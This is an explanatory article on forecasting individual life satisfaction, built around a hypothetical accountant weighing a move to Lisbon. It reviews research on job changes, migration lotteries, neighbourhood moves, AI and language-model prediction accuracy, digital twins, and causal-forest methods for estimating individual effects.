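The pattern varies between people. In a 2009 study by Boswell and colleagues, as summarised by the Australian trade publication HRM Online, people who had liked their previous job showed almost no honeymoon or hangover. Those who had disliked it showed a slight rise in job satisfaction in the first three months and a slight fall later. A forecaster would therefore want to know how much Ana dislikes accounting, and whether she always has or only since January.

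Chadi and Hetschko (2014) studied job changes in German panel data and found that job satisfaction rose most after people quit and least after their company closed (summarised in LSE's *Changing jobs does not necessarily bring you happiness*). Other kinds of job change fell in between, and the pattern did not depend on age, gender or education. Workers rarely choose closures, so studying them reduces the bias from people leaving at a low point. The smaller gain after closures suggests that a new job does not by itself make people much more satisfied. Ana could still gain more by resigning, because she would be choosing her next job, while many of the workers who lost theirs had to take what they could find.

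Chadi and Hetschko also show that the honeymoon can hide patterns in survey data. People on fixed-term contracts are more likely to be new in their jobs, and their early enthusiasm hid the link between this type of contract and job satisfaction until the researchers accounted for how new people were in their jobs. An AI system that knew Ana's contract type but not her start date could be misled in the same way.

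Most of this evidence concerns people who changed employer, while Ana would also be changing occupation. In the British Household Panel Survey from 1991 to 2008, the initial rise in satisfaction occurred mainly among people who changed both. Their satisfaction with the work itself then declined steadily for at least six years. If Ana followed that average, a forecast would show her considerably more satisfied with the work in her first year than in her sixth.

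People who change careers may also differ from other people in ways that affect their happiness. In *A longitudinal study of the determinants and outcomes of career change*, Carless and Arnup (2011) used an Australian household panel to examine who changes careers and what happens afterwards. They considered openness to new experience, extraversion, confidence, age, children, education and years in the occupation as possible influences on the decision. Several of these could also affect later wellbeing, so a forecaster who matched Ana to other former accountants only by age and salary could be comparing her with very different people.

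These studies of new jobs all measure job satisfaction, which is only one part of life satisfaction, so Ana could love teaching and still be lonely every weekend.

### Winning the right to emigrate

The strongest evidence on moving abroad comes from a much poorer country than Britain. In 2002, New Zealand began admitting an extra 250 people a year from Tonga, a Pacific island kingdom, and used a lottery to choose among applicants. About one in ten won, and winners then had to find a job in New Zealand. Stillman and colleagues compared winners with losers. Some winners had not moved, so they used the lottery to adjust for this, much as Levitt used his coin. They interviewed the migrants an average of about 11 months after arrival, and again nearly three years later.

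| Measure | Lottery losers' average, later survey | Effect of migrating after about 1 year | Effect after about 4 years (95% range) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weekly wage, NZ$ | 105 | +321 | +406 (335 to 477) |
| How often happy in the past month, 1–5 | 4.33 | −0.13 | −0.67 (−0.89 to −0.45) |
| Other mental health questions, 4–20 | 12.54 | +1.78 | +3.17 (2.4 to 4.0) |
| Place on a ladder from poor to rich, 1–10 | 6.13 | – | +0.04 (−0.25 to 0.33) |
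| Place on a ladder of respect, 1–10 | 6.76 | – | −0.94 (−1.3 to −0.6) |
| Whether income meets needs, 1–4 | 2.21 | – | +0.25 (0.04 to 0.47) |

The migrants' wages rose enormously, but after four years they were happy less of the time than they would have been in Tonga. Yet their mental health was better on the other four mental health questions combined, which asked how calm, cheerful, nervous and downhearted they had been. Measures can therefore disagree even when they all ask about recent feelings. The survey didn't ask about life satisfaction. A prediction that these migrants would "be happier" would have been wrong on the happiness question and arguably right on the other four combined.

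Lost status may explain some of this. Many of the migrants had been nurses, teachers or public servants in Tonga, earning more than 73 per cent of people there. In New Zealand they started as farmhands, janitors and labourers, on about three-quarters of the median wage. Ana would probably take a pay cut rather than get the large rise the Tongans did, so their averages can't simply be applied to her. She might still feel a similar loss of status, going from experienced accountant to trainee with imperfect Portuguese.

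Migrants' own recollections suggested that moving had helped them more than the comparison with lottery losers did. Men placed their present lives about three-quarters of a step above their remembered lives in Tonga on the ladder from poor to rich, and two-thirds of a step above them on the ladder of respect. Compared with the lottery losers, however, migrants had gained nothing on the first ladder and had fallen almost a full step on the second. Stillman and colleagues suggest that seeing New Zealand had led the migrants to rate their old lives lower. If a friend tells Ana that life is far better since moving, the friend may be judging the present accurately but underrating life before the move. An AI system that learned about emigration mostly from such recollections could overestimate its benefits.

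Survey data from people who had not moved would have misled a forecaster as well. Among people in Tonga, those with an extra NZ$100 a week stood about half a step higher on both ladders. If we ignore changes in where the migrants ranked among other earners, that pattern predicts that a rise of NZ$406 would move them up about two steps on each. The language models that Pataranutaporn and Powdthavee tested could go wrong in the same way, since the tests covered only people's current lives.

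The study is limited because everyone in it had applied to leave, and because the number of losing households interviewed fell from 124 to 75 between surveys. Despite the lottery, winners in the sample were more likely than losers to have had a job beforehand, but adjusting for this hardly changed the results.

The ranges in the table show how uncertain the averages are, and individuals vary much more. The first-year gain on the four other mental health questions was about one standard deviation, which is roughly how far a typical person's score is from the average. If scores followed a bell curve, a randomly chosen migrant would have scored higher than a randomly chosen person from the comparison group about three times in four. That is a large effect by the standards of this research, but many migrants still had worse scores than people who stayed.

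### Moving to a safer neighbourhood

In the Tongan study, income rose but people felt happy less often. Moving to Opportunity, an American experiment, found a gain in happiness with no detectable gain in income. Between 1994 and 1998, it enrolled 4,604 families living in public housing in very poor parts of Baltimore, Boston, Chicago, Los Angeles and New York. A lottery gave some of them vouchers towards private rent, and one version was valid only in neighbourhoods with little poverty. About three-quarters of applicants said getting away from gangs and drugs was one of their two main reasons for wanting to move.

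*Neighborhood Effects on the Long-Term Well-Being of Low-Income Adults* (Ludwig et al., 2012) reports the results. Ten to fifteen years after the lottery, interviewers asked adults whether they were very happy, pretty happy or not too happy. Those offered a voucher were on average 0.098 standard deviations happier than those not offered one (95 per cent confidence interval 0.02 to 0.17). The estimated effects on physical and mental health were also positive, but less certain.

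Only about half of the adults offered a voucher used it to move. If the offer did nothing for the rest, the gain for those who used it was roughly twice the average gain among everyone offered one, or about 0.2 standard deviations. If happiness follows a bell curve, there is still only about a 53 per cent chance that a randomly chosen adult who was offered a voucher would be happier than one who wasn't.

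The gain was small compared with the differences between people, but it could still matter a good deal to these families. Ludwig and his co-authors estimate that living in a neighbourhood with a poverty rate 13 percentage points lower raised happiness by as much as the difference in happiness between people whose annual incomes differ by $13,000. The families without vouchers had an average income of about $20,000. The gain had also lasted more than a decade.

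Families offered vouchers differed from the others most in where they lived. Families without vouchers also moved, about 2.2 times on average during the study, and the offer of a voucher added only about 0.6 moves. The experiment therefore does not show that moving in itself makes people happier. A forecaster would need to know what Ana was leaving and where she was going. If she has a safe street in Leeds and good friends nearby, she has less to escape than these families did.

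Most people who move within a country do so without a lottery, so the results are harder to interpret. German home buyers in Odermatt and Stutzer's panel study became more satisfied with their lives after moving. But they had chosen when and where to buy, and many may have moved when their lives were already improving, perhaps because of a promotion or a new relationship. Such data could help a forecaster describe what usually follows a move, but they are weaker evidence of what the move caused.

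A move can also affect members of the same household differently. In *Long-Term Neighborhood Effects on Low-Income Families*, another analysis of the American experiment, Ludwig, Duncan and colleagues found that adults' wellbeing rose, while girls did better on some measures and boys did worse. A mother who relied on a forecast of her own happiness would not have learned about the risk to her son.

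## How accurately can AI predict one person's life satisfaction?

Studies of movers and job changers estimate averages, but Ana wants a prediction of her own life satisfaction. Researchers have tested two kinds of AI system that could make one. They train a statistical model on a survey in which thousands of people described their circumstances and rated their lives. The model finds the combination of facts that best predicts those ratings, then uses it to predict a new person's rating. The other kind is a language model, the sort of system behind a chatbot, which is trained on large amounts of text. Researchers give it a written description of a person and ask how that person would rate their life, usually without showing it any ratings from the survey.

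Most of the tests work in the same way. A person has already rated her life, the researchers hide the rating, and the system guesses it. The simplest way to score the guesses is the mean absolute error, which is the average distance between guess and answer:

$$\text{mean absolute error} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left|\text{predicted}_i - \text{actual}_i\right|$$

Suppose a system predicts 7 for three people who answered 8, 6 and 3. It misses by 1, 1 and 4 points, so its mean absolute error is 2. Guesses that are too high do not cancel out guesses that are too low.

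### How much a survey reveals

In *Machine learning in the prediction of human wellbeing*, Oparina, Kaiser and colleagues (2025) used surveys of more than a million people in Germany, the UK and the US. They compared ordinary linear regression, which adds up a contribution from each fact about a person, with more flexible machine-learning methods. The best of these methods was gradient boosting, which builds a small decision tree, fits a second tree to the errors of the first, and repeats this many times. *Human Wellbeing and Machine Learning* (Oparina, Tkatchenko and colleagues, 2022), an earlier working paper from the same project, explains that each model learned from 80 per cent of the people and then predicted the ratings of the other 20 per cent, so it could not do well just by memorising the answers.

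The score here is R-squared, which compares a model's errors with those of someone who guesses the average for everybody:

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\text{sum of squared errors}}{\text{sum of squared errors from guessing the average}}$$

A perfect model scores 1, and a model no better than guessing the average scores 0.

| Survey | Regression, basic facts | Gradient boosting, basic facts | Regression, all facts | Gradient boosting, all facts |
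|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.28 | 0.32 |
| UK | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.22 | 0.24 |
| US | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.27 | 0.28 |

The basic facts include age, sex, health, income, work and marital status. "All facts" adds nearly everything else in the survey, for a total of around 450 variables in the German and British data. Adding information about people improved predictions far more than using a more sophisticated method. In Britain, two of the three most useful variables were how much people worried and how relaxed they felt. Ana would therefore probably get a better forecast by describing her temperament than by using a more sophisticated program.

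Oparina and colleagues regard an R-squared of 0.30 as roughly the limit for survey data of this kind. At that level, the typical error (the square root of the average squared error) is still 84 per cent of what it would be if the model predicted the average for everyone, so hundreds of facts about a person remove only about a sixth of the error. No system could remove all of the remaining error, because people give slightly different ratings when an interviewer asks them again. Oparina and colleagues estimate that an R-squared of 0.30 captures about half of the predictable variation.

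Some studies report much higher figures, but for an easier task. Khan, Hasan and colleagues (2024) trained models on a Danish survey to classify people as content or not content with their lives. Their best model was right 93.8 per cent of the time, but one group was far larger than the other. If 93 people in 100 are content, a program that always answers "content" will be right 93 per cent of the time without ever identifying someone who isn't. On the macro F1 score, which gives both groups equal weight, the Danish model scored 73 per cent.

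### Language models that read a profile

In their test of 64,000 people, Pataranutaporn and colleagues measured errors in points on a life satisfaction scale from 1 to 10, which makes the results easier to apply to Ana. Two simple regression methods had a mean absolute error of 1.37 points. GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.3 70B both had an error of 1.57, Gemma 3 27B had the largest at 1.80, and Claude 3.5 Haiku was in between. The regression methods had the advantage of being trained on other people's ratings from the same survey, but anyone who builds a happiness forecast can train it on such ratings too.

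By a rough estimate, the best of the four language models did a little better than someone who always guessed the average rating for a person's income group, and the worst did no better. In the larger sample from the same survey programme that Powdthavee used, ratings among people at the same income level had an average standard deviation of 2.17. If ratings followed a bell curve, which they don't quite, those guesses would miss by about 1.7 points on average.

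Even the regression error of 1.37 is large compared with the half-point gap between Ana's forecasts for Lisbon (7.4) and Leeds (6.9). If errors follow a bell curve, about two people in three will be within 1.7 points of their predicted score. A model with this error should therefore give Leeds a likely range of about 5.2 to 8.6, but Ana's forecast gave 6.2 to 7.6. Errors may be smaller in Britain than across 64 countries, and a system with more information about Ana could justify a narrower range. But if a chatbot has only her profile and gives her a range as narrow as 6.2 to 7.6, she should ask where it came from.

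All the models were most accurate for people who rated their lives between 6 and 8 and least accurate for people at 4 or below, for whom a warning would be most useful. The language models had particular trouble with these people. If Ana would rate her life at 3 in Lisbon, a forecast from one of these models would probably be much too high.

Pataranutaporn and colleagues then examined which facts influenced the predictions. Most of the language models treated education as a strong source of satisfaction, although in the survey it made little difference once income, work and marriage were taken into account. They overestimated the harm from unemployment and poor health, and gave too little weight to income and to how much freedom people felt they had over their lives. The error about freedom could matter to Ana, who might move partly to gain more control over her working life.

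Differences between countries nearly disappeared in the language models' predictions. After adjustment for personal circumstances, countries' actual average life satisfaction ranged from 2.1 points below the American level to 1.0 above it. The models' predictions mostly stayed within half a point of that level, even though every profile named the person's country. Models that understate these differences so much are doubtful guides for choosing between Britain and Portugal. Even an accurate estimate of the gap between two countries' averages would not show how moving would affect Ana.

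### Unicorns and dinosaurs

Pataranutaporn and colleagues suspected that language models make these errors because they rely on how similar phrases sound in ordinary writing. For instance, people often write about education as a mark of success, so a model might predict that educated people are much happier.

To test this, researchers invented facts that no model could have seen before, such as listening to unicorn voices and having a dinosaur companion. They gave the models fabricated research papers linking one of the pair to higher life satisfaction and the other to lower. They also wrote five phrases whose meanings shifted gradually from one to the other, and left these out of the papers. Then they asked the models to predict life satisfaction for 400 made-up people per phrase.

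The predictions of GPT, Gemma and Llama shifted smoothly from one end of the series to the other, including for the five phrases that were new to them. When the researchers swapped which end was good for people, the pattern reversed. Unrelated papers in the same style produced no such pattern. Claude's predictions moved in the same direction, but too little to distinguish from chance.

The researchers conclude that language models often treat similar wording as if it meant similar effects. The experiment shows that three of the models generalise this way, but it is weaker evidence that this caused their mistakes about real people. Nobody knows how dinosaur companions affect life satisfaction, so a guess halfway between two known cases isn't unreasonable. With real facts, generalising this way causes errors only when people with similar descriptions differ in life satisfaction. "Moved to Lisbon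 to teach" may lead to such an error, because it resembles many cheerful articles about starting a new life somewhere sunny.

*Simulating human well-being with large language models* (Pataranutaporn, Powdthavee and colleagues, 2025), the journal version of the study, concludes in its abstract that language models are not a valid or ethical replacement for asking people directly.

### Newer models and the missing variety

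Those four language models are now old, and they were fairly small at the time. Powdthavee collected predictions from six newer ones in September 2026. Each model returned a whole number from 1 to 10 for each person, with no explanation.

The models roughly matched the real link between income and life satisfaction. Each step up a ten-step income scale was associated with an extra 0.22 points of life satisfaction in people's actual ratings and between 0.24 and 0.28 points in the models' predictions. But the predictions varied much less from person to person than the actual ratings did.

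| Source | Reasoning setting | Average spread within income groups | Reduction in spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| People's own ratings | – | 2.17 | – |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Provider's default | 1.64 | 24% |
| Gemma 4 31B | None specified | 1.02 | 53% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Off | 0.98 | 55% |
| Qwen 3.7 Plus | Off | 0.95 | 56% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | None specified | 0.90 | 59% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | Off | 0.86 | 60% |

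It is tempting to read the last column as a ranking from best to worst, but some loss of variety is what we should expect from a good forecaster. Someone who knows little about a person should guess close to the average. For the best possible guesses, the spread shrinks in a predictable way:

$$\frac{\text{spread of predictions}}{\text{spread of actual ratings}} = \sqrt{R^2}$$

With an R-squared of 0.30, the standard deviation of ideal predictions would be about 45 per cent smaller than that of people's actual ratings (a ratio of 0.55). In Powdthavee's data, the regression's predictions also varied less than the actual ratings. Gemini's predictions had a wider spread, which could mean that they distinguished between people more accurately or that they were more extreme than the available information justified. The study doesn't report mean absolute errors, so we can't tell which.

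The models' predictions vary less than real people's scores, which misleads anyone who uses them to see how lives might turn out. Suppose Ana asks a chatbot to imagine a hundred people like her who became teachers in Lisbon, and nearly all of them rate their life satisfaction between 6 and 8. She may conclude that the move is safe, but a real group with her profile would include more people who score 3 and more who score 10.

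Powdthavee also took 2,000 profiles and had Claude Sonnet 5 predict each person's life satisfaction at all ten income levels, leaving everything else unchanged. Claude raised its prediction by 0.15 points for each step up in income. Ana could do something similar with a chatbot by changing "accountant in Leeds" to "teacher in Lisbon" and comparing the two predictions. But the experiment measured only how Claude's predictions responded to edited profiles, not whether people's own ratings would rise by the same amount if they had more money.

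These six are mostly the smaller or cheaper models in their families, and at least three had reasoning turned off. A stronger model with reasoning turned on might predict more accurately. No published study appears to have tested the strongest current models on individual ratings of life satisfaction from 1 to 10. The closest test of a stronger model covered other questions.

### Simulating a particular person

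A survey profile leaves out most of what Ana would tell a friend. Park, Zou and colleagues had an AI interview 1,052 American adults for about two hours each, asking for their life stories and their views on society (*AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, first released in 2024 and since revised). A language model then read each transcript and answered survey questions as it predicted that person would.

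The original version became known for a figure of 85 per cent. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) explain in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* that this figure is the simulation's accuracy divided by how often people repeated their own answers when they retook the survey. The adjustment is fair, since a simulation can't be expected to match people better than they match themselves. But it also makes weak methods look good, as the figures from the revised version show. The revision uses Claude Opus 5.5, and the last column here applies the same division.

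| Method | Answers matched | As a share of people's own consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35% | 44% |
| Most common answer for everyone | 59.3% | 75% |
| Simulation from demographic facts | 60.4% | 76% |
| Simulation from the interview | 69.4% | 87% |
| Simulation from interview and survey answers | 72.8% | 92% |
| Same person two weeks later | 79.5% | 100% |

Always picking the most popular answer reaches 75 per cent. The interview still helps and, together with survey answers, closes about two-thirds of the gap between that baseline and people's own consistency. Simulated answers vary less than people's, but the interview and survey raise their spread from 70 per cent of the human figure, with demographic facts alone, to 87 per cent. Most of the benefit doesn't require the full two-hour interview. When Park and colleagues removed 80 per cent of each transcript, accuracy fell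 only from 69.4 to 67.1 per cent.

Part of this success comes from people having already said the answer, or something close to it. The researchers estimate that people directly stated the answer to about one question in ten in their interviews, and gave some basis for working it out for about four in ten more. For example, a student who mentions her classes probably has no boss. Ana's interview could include plenty about how she feels in Leeds, but not how she feels in a Portuguese classroom, because she doesn't have those feelings yet.

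The simulations also predicted attitudes better than behaviour. In five economic games played for real money, adding the interview and survey answers did not improve the predictions. No simulation based on a description of the person predicted people's choices more accurately than guessing the average would have. The models predicted that people would act more like textbook profit-seekers than they did.

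### When the questions are new

Peng and colleagues ran a harder test using "digital twins", which are language models that each answer in place of one real person. They gave each twin that person's answers to more than 500 questions about personality, thinking skills, money and other topics. The same people then took part in 19 new studies, and the researchers compared 164 of their responses with those of their twins.

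Accuracy here is 1 minus the average error divided by the range of the scale. If a person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and their AI twin answers 6, the accuracy is 0.83. The twins averaged 0.748. Models that knew only 14 demographic facts averaged 0.746, which was not significantly different, and models that knew nothing about the person averaged 0.734. Random answers scored 0.629. Giving the twins several hundred more of each person's answers therefore made almost no difference to how close their guesses were.

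They did make some difference to how the twins ranked people. The correlation between twins' and humans' answers averaged 0.20, compared with 0.15 for the models given demographic facts. Peng and colleagues give the example of two people who rate their lack of control at 2 and 4 out of 7. A model given only their demographics might predict 3 for both, while their twins might predict 3 and 5. Every prediction is off by one point, but the twins' predictions correctly show who feels less in control. A correlation of 0.20 is still weak, and the researchers compare it with the link between height and intelligence.

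One possible reason Park's simulations did so much better than Peng's is the language model. Peng's main results use GPT-4.1, which is much older than Claude Opus 5.5, and in Park and colleagues' revised study the full simulations agreed with the real person more often than with a generic one, the reverse of what Peng's twins did. But Peng and colleagues tried several other models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, and their best correlation was only 0.23. Another possible reason is that Park's questions came from a standard American survey about subjects the interviews often touched on, while Peng's covered unfamiliar situations. The two studies calculate their scores differently, so we can't compare the numbers directly. If the novelty of the questions matters, that is worrying for Ana, because a question about her life as a teacher abroad is further from her past answers than most of Peng's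 questions were from the participants' past answers.

Models built for this purpose are improving. *A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour* (Ye, Huo and colleagues, 2026) introduces Chiron, a language model trained on people's questionnaires, writing and decisions. From part of a person's record, it predicts answers the researchers have withheld. Its average accuracy across 29 areas was 0.50, compared with 0.39 to 0.42 for leading general-purpose models. This substantial gain held for people and subjects that were not in Chiron's training data. It also suggests that general chatbots, which most people would consult, are not the best tool for these predictions.

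When patients cannot speak for themselves, doctors often ask a relative what the patient would want, and one study compared models with people at this task. *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025), from the Institute of the History and Ethics in Medicine, describes models trained on data from 1,811 Swiss participants in a survey of older Europeans. The models were up to 70.6 per cent accurate in predicting whether a person would want resuscitation if their heart stopped, and they were more accurate than the participants' own partners. This gives some support to the idea that a model could predict Ana's wishes better than her family could. But the study tested predictions of what people said they wanted, whereas Ana needs to know how satisfied she will be, and she may want very much to live in Lisbon and still be unhappy there.

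### Predicting years ahead

Ana needs a prediction about the future, and researchers have long tried to predict how lives will go. In 2017, the Fragile Families Challenge invited teams to predict six outcomes for 15-year-olds and their households, using interviews with more than 4,200 families that went back to the children's births. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) reports results for the 160 models they submitted. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing the average, the best scores were 0.23 for material hardship and 0.19 for school grades. For whether a parent would be laid off, the best score was 0.03, barely better than guessing the average.

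Perhaps those teams had too few families to learn from. The life2vec project trained a transformer, the type of network that language models use, on official records of six million Danes. *LifeSentence* (2026) describes it as evidence that the sequence of events in a life helps to predict death and other outcomes, but notes that training such a model from scratch takes a large dataset. LifeSentence avoids this problem by turning each event in a person's life into a sentence and training an existing language model on those sentences. Users can then prompt the model to continue a life until retirement, or to connect an early history with a later outcome.

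More computing power has not made predictions from ordinary survey data much more accurate. In October 2026, *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds of Life Outcomes* extended the approach of the Fragile Families Challenge from six outcomes to hundreds. The researchers trained thousands of models for each outcome, millions in all, but the models predicted the outcomes poorly.

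Few of these projects predict wellbeing. In *A model to forecast the two-year variation of subjective wellbeing* (2023), Trescato, Roversi and colleagues used data on 9,422 Europeans aged over 50 to predict whether a person's score on a 12-question wellbeing scale would fall over the next two years. Their predictions were based on the person's health, finances and social life. The best model was right 65 per cent of the time. Given one person whose score later fell and one whose score didn't, it would identify the person whose score fell about 66 times in 100, compared with 50 for random guessing.

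The most useful predictor was the person's initial wellbeing. This may partly reflect regression to the mean, since someone interviewed during an unusually good week will probably score lower next time, whatever happens in between. The model also predicts only the direction of the change, so it treats a one-point fall the same as a much larger one. And it doesn't compare what would happen to the same person under two different decisions, which is the individual effect Ana wants to know.

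### Would the AI beat Ana's own guess?

Ana could tell a system how satisfied she is today instead of having it guess. The tests usually make the guess harder on purpose by withholding related answers. Powdthavee removed the survey's happiness question from every profile, and Oparina and colleagues left out people's satisfaction with their jobs, homes and other parts of life. A real forecast can use such answers. If Ana tells the system that she rates her life at 7, it may predict her rating in three years more accurately than these results suggest, at least if she stays in Leeds. Her 7 is likely to be less useful for predicting her satisfaction in Lisbon, because it describes the life she would be leaving.

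We also can't tell whether people or machines predict better by comparing their reported errors directly. Widowed people in the German panel underestimated their later satisfaction by 0.63 points on average, but overestimates and underestimates partly cancel out in that figure. Regression missed by 1.37 points in the test across 64 countries, which counts every miss in full, whether too high or too low. The widowed people were also predicting five years ahead.

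A fair comparison would have people and an AI system predict the same later ratings of life satisfaction. No published study seems to have done this for ratings made after a major choice. *Hi-EF* (2024) treats affective forecasting as a machine learning task, citing people's poor record at it, but it predicts how someone will feel during a conversation, using facial expressions, words and tone of voice. Even if a system did this well, Ana would learn little from it about her third year of teaching.

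A study to test this would recruit people deciding whether to move or change careers. Each person would predict their life satisfaction in three years under both options, first immediately and then after imagining an ordinary day. A language model would make the same predictions from an interview, and a regression would make them from a few basic facts. Three years later, the researchers would check which predictions were closest to each person's actual life satisfaction under the option they chose. They should also test the average of the person's and the language model's predictions, since the two may make different mistakes.

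Researchers could start sooner with existing data. The German panel that Odermatt and Stutzer used already contains people's own five-year predictions of their life satisfaction and their later ratings. Researchers could train a model on some of those people and test whether it predicts the others' later ratings more accurately than they did themselves. A regression trained only on earlier years would be safer than a language model, whose training data might include what happened in Germany in the meantime. Few people in the panel would have been about to emigrate and retrain, but the test would at least compare predictions about the future.

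## Can a forecast tell one person which of two lives will go better?

Even if a language model could predict life satisfaction better than people can, Ana would still need to know the individual effect of moving, which is her wellbeing if she moves minus her wellbeing if she doesn't:

$$\text{individual effect} = \text{rating in Lisbon} - \text{rating in Leeds}$$

If Ana moves and rates her life at 7 in three years, nobody will ever know how she would have rated it had she stayed. Psychiatrists have the same problem, since each patient either gets a treatment or doesn't. Sverdrup, Petukhova and Wager (2025) explain in *Estimating Treatment Effect Heterogeneity in Psychiatry* that researchers can estimate a treatment's average effect on patients with particular characteristics, but not its effect on a single patient.

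### Errors in a level and errors in a difference

A forecast that is poor at predicting how satisfied Ana will be can still be good at predicting the difference, because errors that affect both cities cancel out. A system might, for instance, underestimate her rating in both because she is more cheerful than her profile suggests. If the errors for the two cities have the same typical size σ and a correlation of ρ, then:

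$$\text{typical error in the difference} = \sigma\sqrt{2(1-\rho)}$$

The regression in the 64-country test had a typical error of about 1.7 points. When it is used to compare two possible lives for one person, the error in the predicted difference depends on how closely the errors in the two forecasts are correlated. The typical error in the difference would be 0.8 points with a correlation of 0.9, 1.7 points with a correlation of 0.5, and 2.4 points if the errors were unrelated. Nobody can measure this correlation directly, because the same person would have to live and rate both lives at the same time.

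Even a very accurate forecast can pick the wrong city. If Ana's real ratings would be 6.0 in Lisbon and 6.5 in Leeds, a system that predicted 6.3 for Lisbon and 6.2 for Leeds would be far more accurate than any in the published tests, but it would still favour Lisbon.

Some facts that improve a prediction of how satisfied Ana will be with her life may not help predict the difference between moving and staying. In the British survey data, how much people worried was among the best predictors of their life satisfaction, but Ana will have the same temperament wherever she lives. Knowing how much she worries helps her choose only if worriers respond to moving differently from other people.

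Ana's own forecast was 7.4 for Lisbon, with a likely range of 5.6 to 8.8, and 6.9 for Leeds, with a likely range of 6.2 to 7.6. If each range covers about two-thirds of the possibilities and the errors roughly follow bell curves, Lisbon has about a 61 per cent chance of being better if the errors in the two forecasts are unrelated, and about 67 per cent if their correlation is 0.8. She can't tell from the two ranges how the errors are related, so she should ask for a range for the difference between the two scores.

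### The same average, different odds

Suppose that people like Ana gain 0.3 points on average from moving. How many of them would be better off depends on how much the individual effects vary. If the effects follow a normal distribution (a bell curve), then:

$$\text{share better off} = \Phi\left(\frac{\text{average effect}}{\text{standard deviation of effects}}\right)$$

Here Φ is the share of a bell curve that lies below a given number of standard deviations above its centre.

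| Standard deviation of effects | Moving is better for | Gain more than 1 point | Lose more than 1 point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 60% | 28% | 14% |
| 0.3 | 84% | 1% | Almost nobody |

With the larger spread, an average gain of 0.3 is little better than a coin toss for predicting whether Ana herself would gain. With the smaller spread, she can be fairly confident of gaining, though most people gain very little.

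The share of people who would be better off moving depends heavily on the assumption of a bell curve. Suppose instead that one person in five gains 2.7 points from moving and the other four each lose 0.3. The average is still 0.3 and the standard deviation is still 1.2, but moving is now better for only 20 per cent of people.

Even a perfect experiment wouldn't show how much the effect of a move varies from person to person. Suppose three people would rate their lives at 5, 6 and 7 in Leeds, and at 5.3, 6.3 and 7.3 in Lisbon. Everyone might gain 0.3, or the person at 5 might rise to 7.3 while the person at 7 falls to 5.3. An experiment that sends some people to Lisbon by lottery and keeps others in Leeds would produce the same two sets of ratings in either case, because each person rates life in only one city.

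### Finding out who gains

Researchers can still improve on a single average by estimating effects for smaller groups. Sverdrup and colleagues give the example of admitting suicidal patients to hospital. Several studies found that admission had no average effect on later suicidal behaviour, but a newer study found that it seemed to help one group of patients and harm another.

A causal forest automates the search for such groups. Applied to moving, it would work roughly as follows:

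1. For each person in the data, it predicts her later rating and her chance of moving from her characteristics, then subtracts these predictions from what actually happened.
2. It looks for a dividing line, such as being over or under 25, that separates people for whom moving seems to have had very different effects. It then divides each group again in the same way.
3. It repeats this with many different trees. To estimate the effect for Ana, it gives most weight to the people who most often end up in her group.

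A causal forest doesn't remove the selection problem, because it can adjust only for differences recorded in the data. It also can't reliably estimate the effect of moving for a kind of person who always moves or never does.

Sverdrup and colleagues tested the method on 2,542 American soldiers who had served in Afghanistan, 1,000 of them under high combat stress. They adjusted for 410 facts about the soldiers from before deployment and found that high stress raised the rate of post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) by about 6 percentage points on average. They then built a forest with data from 60 per cent of the soldiers and checked it on the rest. Among the quarter predicted to be least affected, high stress made almost no difference. Among the fifth predicted to be most affected, its effect was about 11 percentage points larger than average, with a standard error of about 5.

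So the forest predicted, to some extent, who would be harmed most, but its performance was statistically indistinguishable from that of two simpler rankings. The first ordered soldiers by their predicted risk of PTSD under high stress, rather than by how much high stress would raise that risk. The second used a single score for recent symptoms. Soldiers who were already in poor mental health tended to be the most affected.

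This is encouraging for ordinary happiness forecasts, because it shows that predicting a level can sometimes identify who has most to lose. The prediction did so here because the soldiers most at risk were also the most affected. A move could have the opposite pattern, if people who are miserable where they live gain most from leaving.

In a study of Chinese adults, *Regular physical activity is associated with slightly lower subsequent depressive symptoms*, a causal forest predicted that exercise would reduce symptoms for about 76 per cent of people. The researchers warn that this is not the share who would benefit, because each prediction is a noisy estimate of an average for similar people. The study also checked whether predicted differences between people matched the estimated ones. The result was 0.66, with a standard error of 0.37, on a measure where 1 is ideal and 0 means the predictions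 pick up no differences.

Neither study is about life satisfaction. The review *How do applied researchers use the Causal Forest?* (2024) lists a study of whether living with their children makes older people in China more satisfied with their lives. No comparable test seems to exist for people who emigrate or retrain.

Another method, described in *On Causal Inference with Model-Based Outcomes* (2024), compares the change in one person's outcome after an event, such as becoming a parent, with the change among people who did not go through it. If the person's outcome would otherwise have changed as theirs did, the estimate is right on average, but it is very noisy for any one person because a bad week before either interview would count as an effect of the event. Ana can't use this method to decide whether to move, since she would have to move first, but researchers could apply it to thousands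 of earlier movers and look for what those who gained had in common.

All of these methods predict Ana's result from other people's. Villiger argues that adding personal data doesn't change this, because the data only narrow her reference class, the group of similar people whose outcomes are used to predict hers. If a system detects that Ana writes warmly about children in her messages, its prediction still depends on a general rule that people who write this way gain more from teaching.

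But a narrower reference class can be very useful. In the earlier example, the average gain was 0.3, with a standard deviation of 1.2. If a forecast explains a quarter of the variation in effects and predicts a gain of 0.9 for Ana, the chance that she would be better off in Lisbon rises from 60 to 81 per cent. If it predicts a loss of 0.3, the chance falls to 39 per cent. She would have good reason to want that forecast, even though about one person in five with a predicted gain of 0.9 would still have been happier in Leeds.

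### Asking someone who has done it

The smallest possible reference class is one other person. Gilbert and colleagues (2009), in *The surprising power of neighborly advice*, found that a single stranger's report can beat a person's own prediction. According to National Geographic's *To predict what will make you happy, ask a stranger*, 33 female students each went on a five-minute speed date with one of eight men. Some first predicted how much they would enjoy it from the man's profile and photograph, and others from one earlier woman's report of how much she had enjoyed meeting him. The report halved the average error. (The abstract counts 25 women, presumably because the first to meet each man could only supply a report.)

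In a second experiment, 88 students wrote a story that would supposedly reveal their personality type. All received the same unflattering result. Students who knew only how one other student had felt about that result predicted their own reaction with 63 per cent less error than those who had read descriptions of the types.

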